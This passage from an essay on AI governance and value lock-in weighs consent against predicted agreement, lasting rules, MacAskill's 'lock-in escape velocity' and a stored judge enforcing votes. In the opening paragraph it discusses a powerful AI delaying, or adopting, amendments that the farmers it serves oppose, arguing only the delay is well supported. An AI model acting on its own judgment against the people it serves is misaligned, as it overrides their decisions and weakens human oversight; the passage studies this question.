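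Another objection is that predicting people's agreement is not the same as getting their consent. If the AI told the farmers that wiser versions of them would accept less water, they could reasonably answer that nobody had asked them. Yudkowsky thought this answer should settle the matter between humans. A politician can't claim to be carrying out someone's wishes if that person has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky made an exception for a powerful AI because obeying a mistaken order might do irreversible harm. That supports letting the AI delay a dangerous amendment and explain what is wrong with it, but it is a weaker reason to let the AI adopt amendments that the farmers oppose.

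### The case for some permanence

In a world that kept every choice open, a group could still take permanent control and remove those choices. If the chance of that were 0.1% each year, it would be about 63% over 1,000 years and over 99% over 5,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that preventing bad values from becoming permanent may require some lasting rule. They suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection.

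Temporary rules would not be enough if someone could use them to gain lasting power. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are secure for ten years and use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". An interim agreement for a shared AI might end the same way unless the leaders had to stand for renewal under a rule they couldn't change.

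In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson reads MacAskill as wanting a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson warns that such a power could itself become the permanent ruler that people had hoped to avoid. The risk is smaller if the permanent rule covers only how people make changes, and if several bodies have to enforce it. A stored judge could help by checking that the AI had obeyed the last vote, without a say in what people voted for.

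Even this judge would need to know what counts as a vote. Finnveden and colleagues think the goals an AI could preserve include having civilisation make its decisions democratically. A judge stored in 2030 might have to decide whether ten thousand copies of one farmer count as ten thousand voters, and whether a farmer whose makers designed her to love the dam can vote on keeping it. If the judge's answer were final, the founders would still be deciding who can vote.
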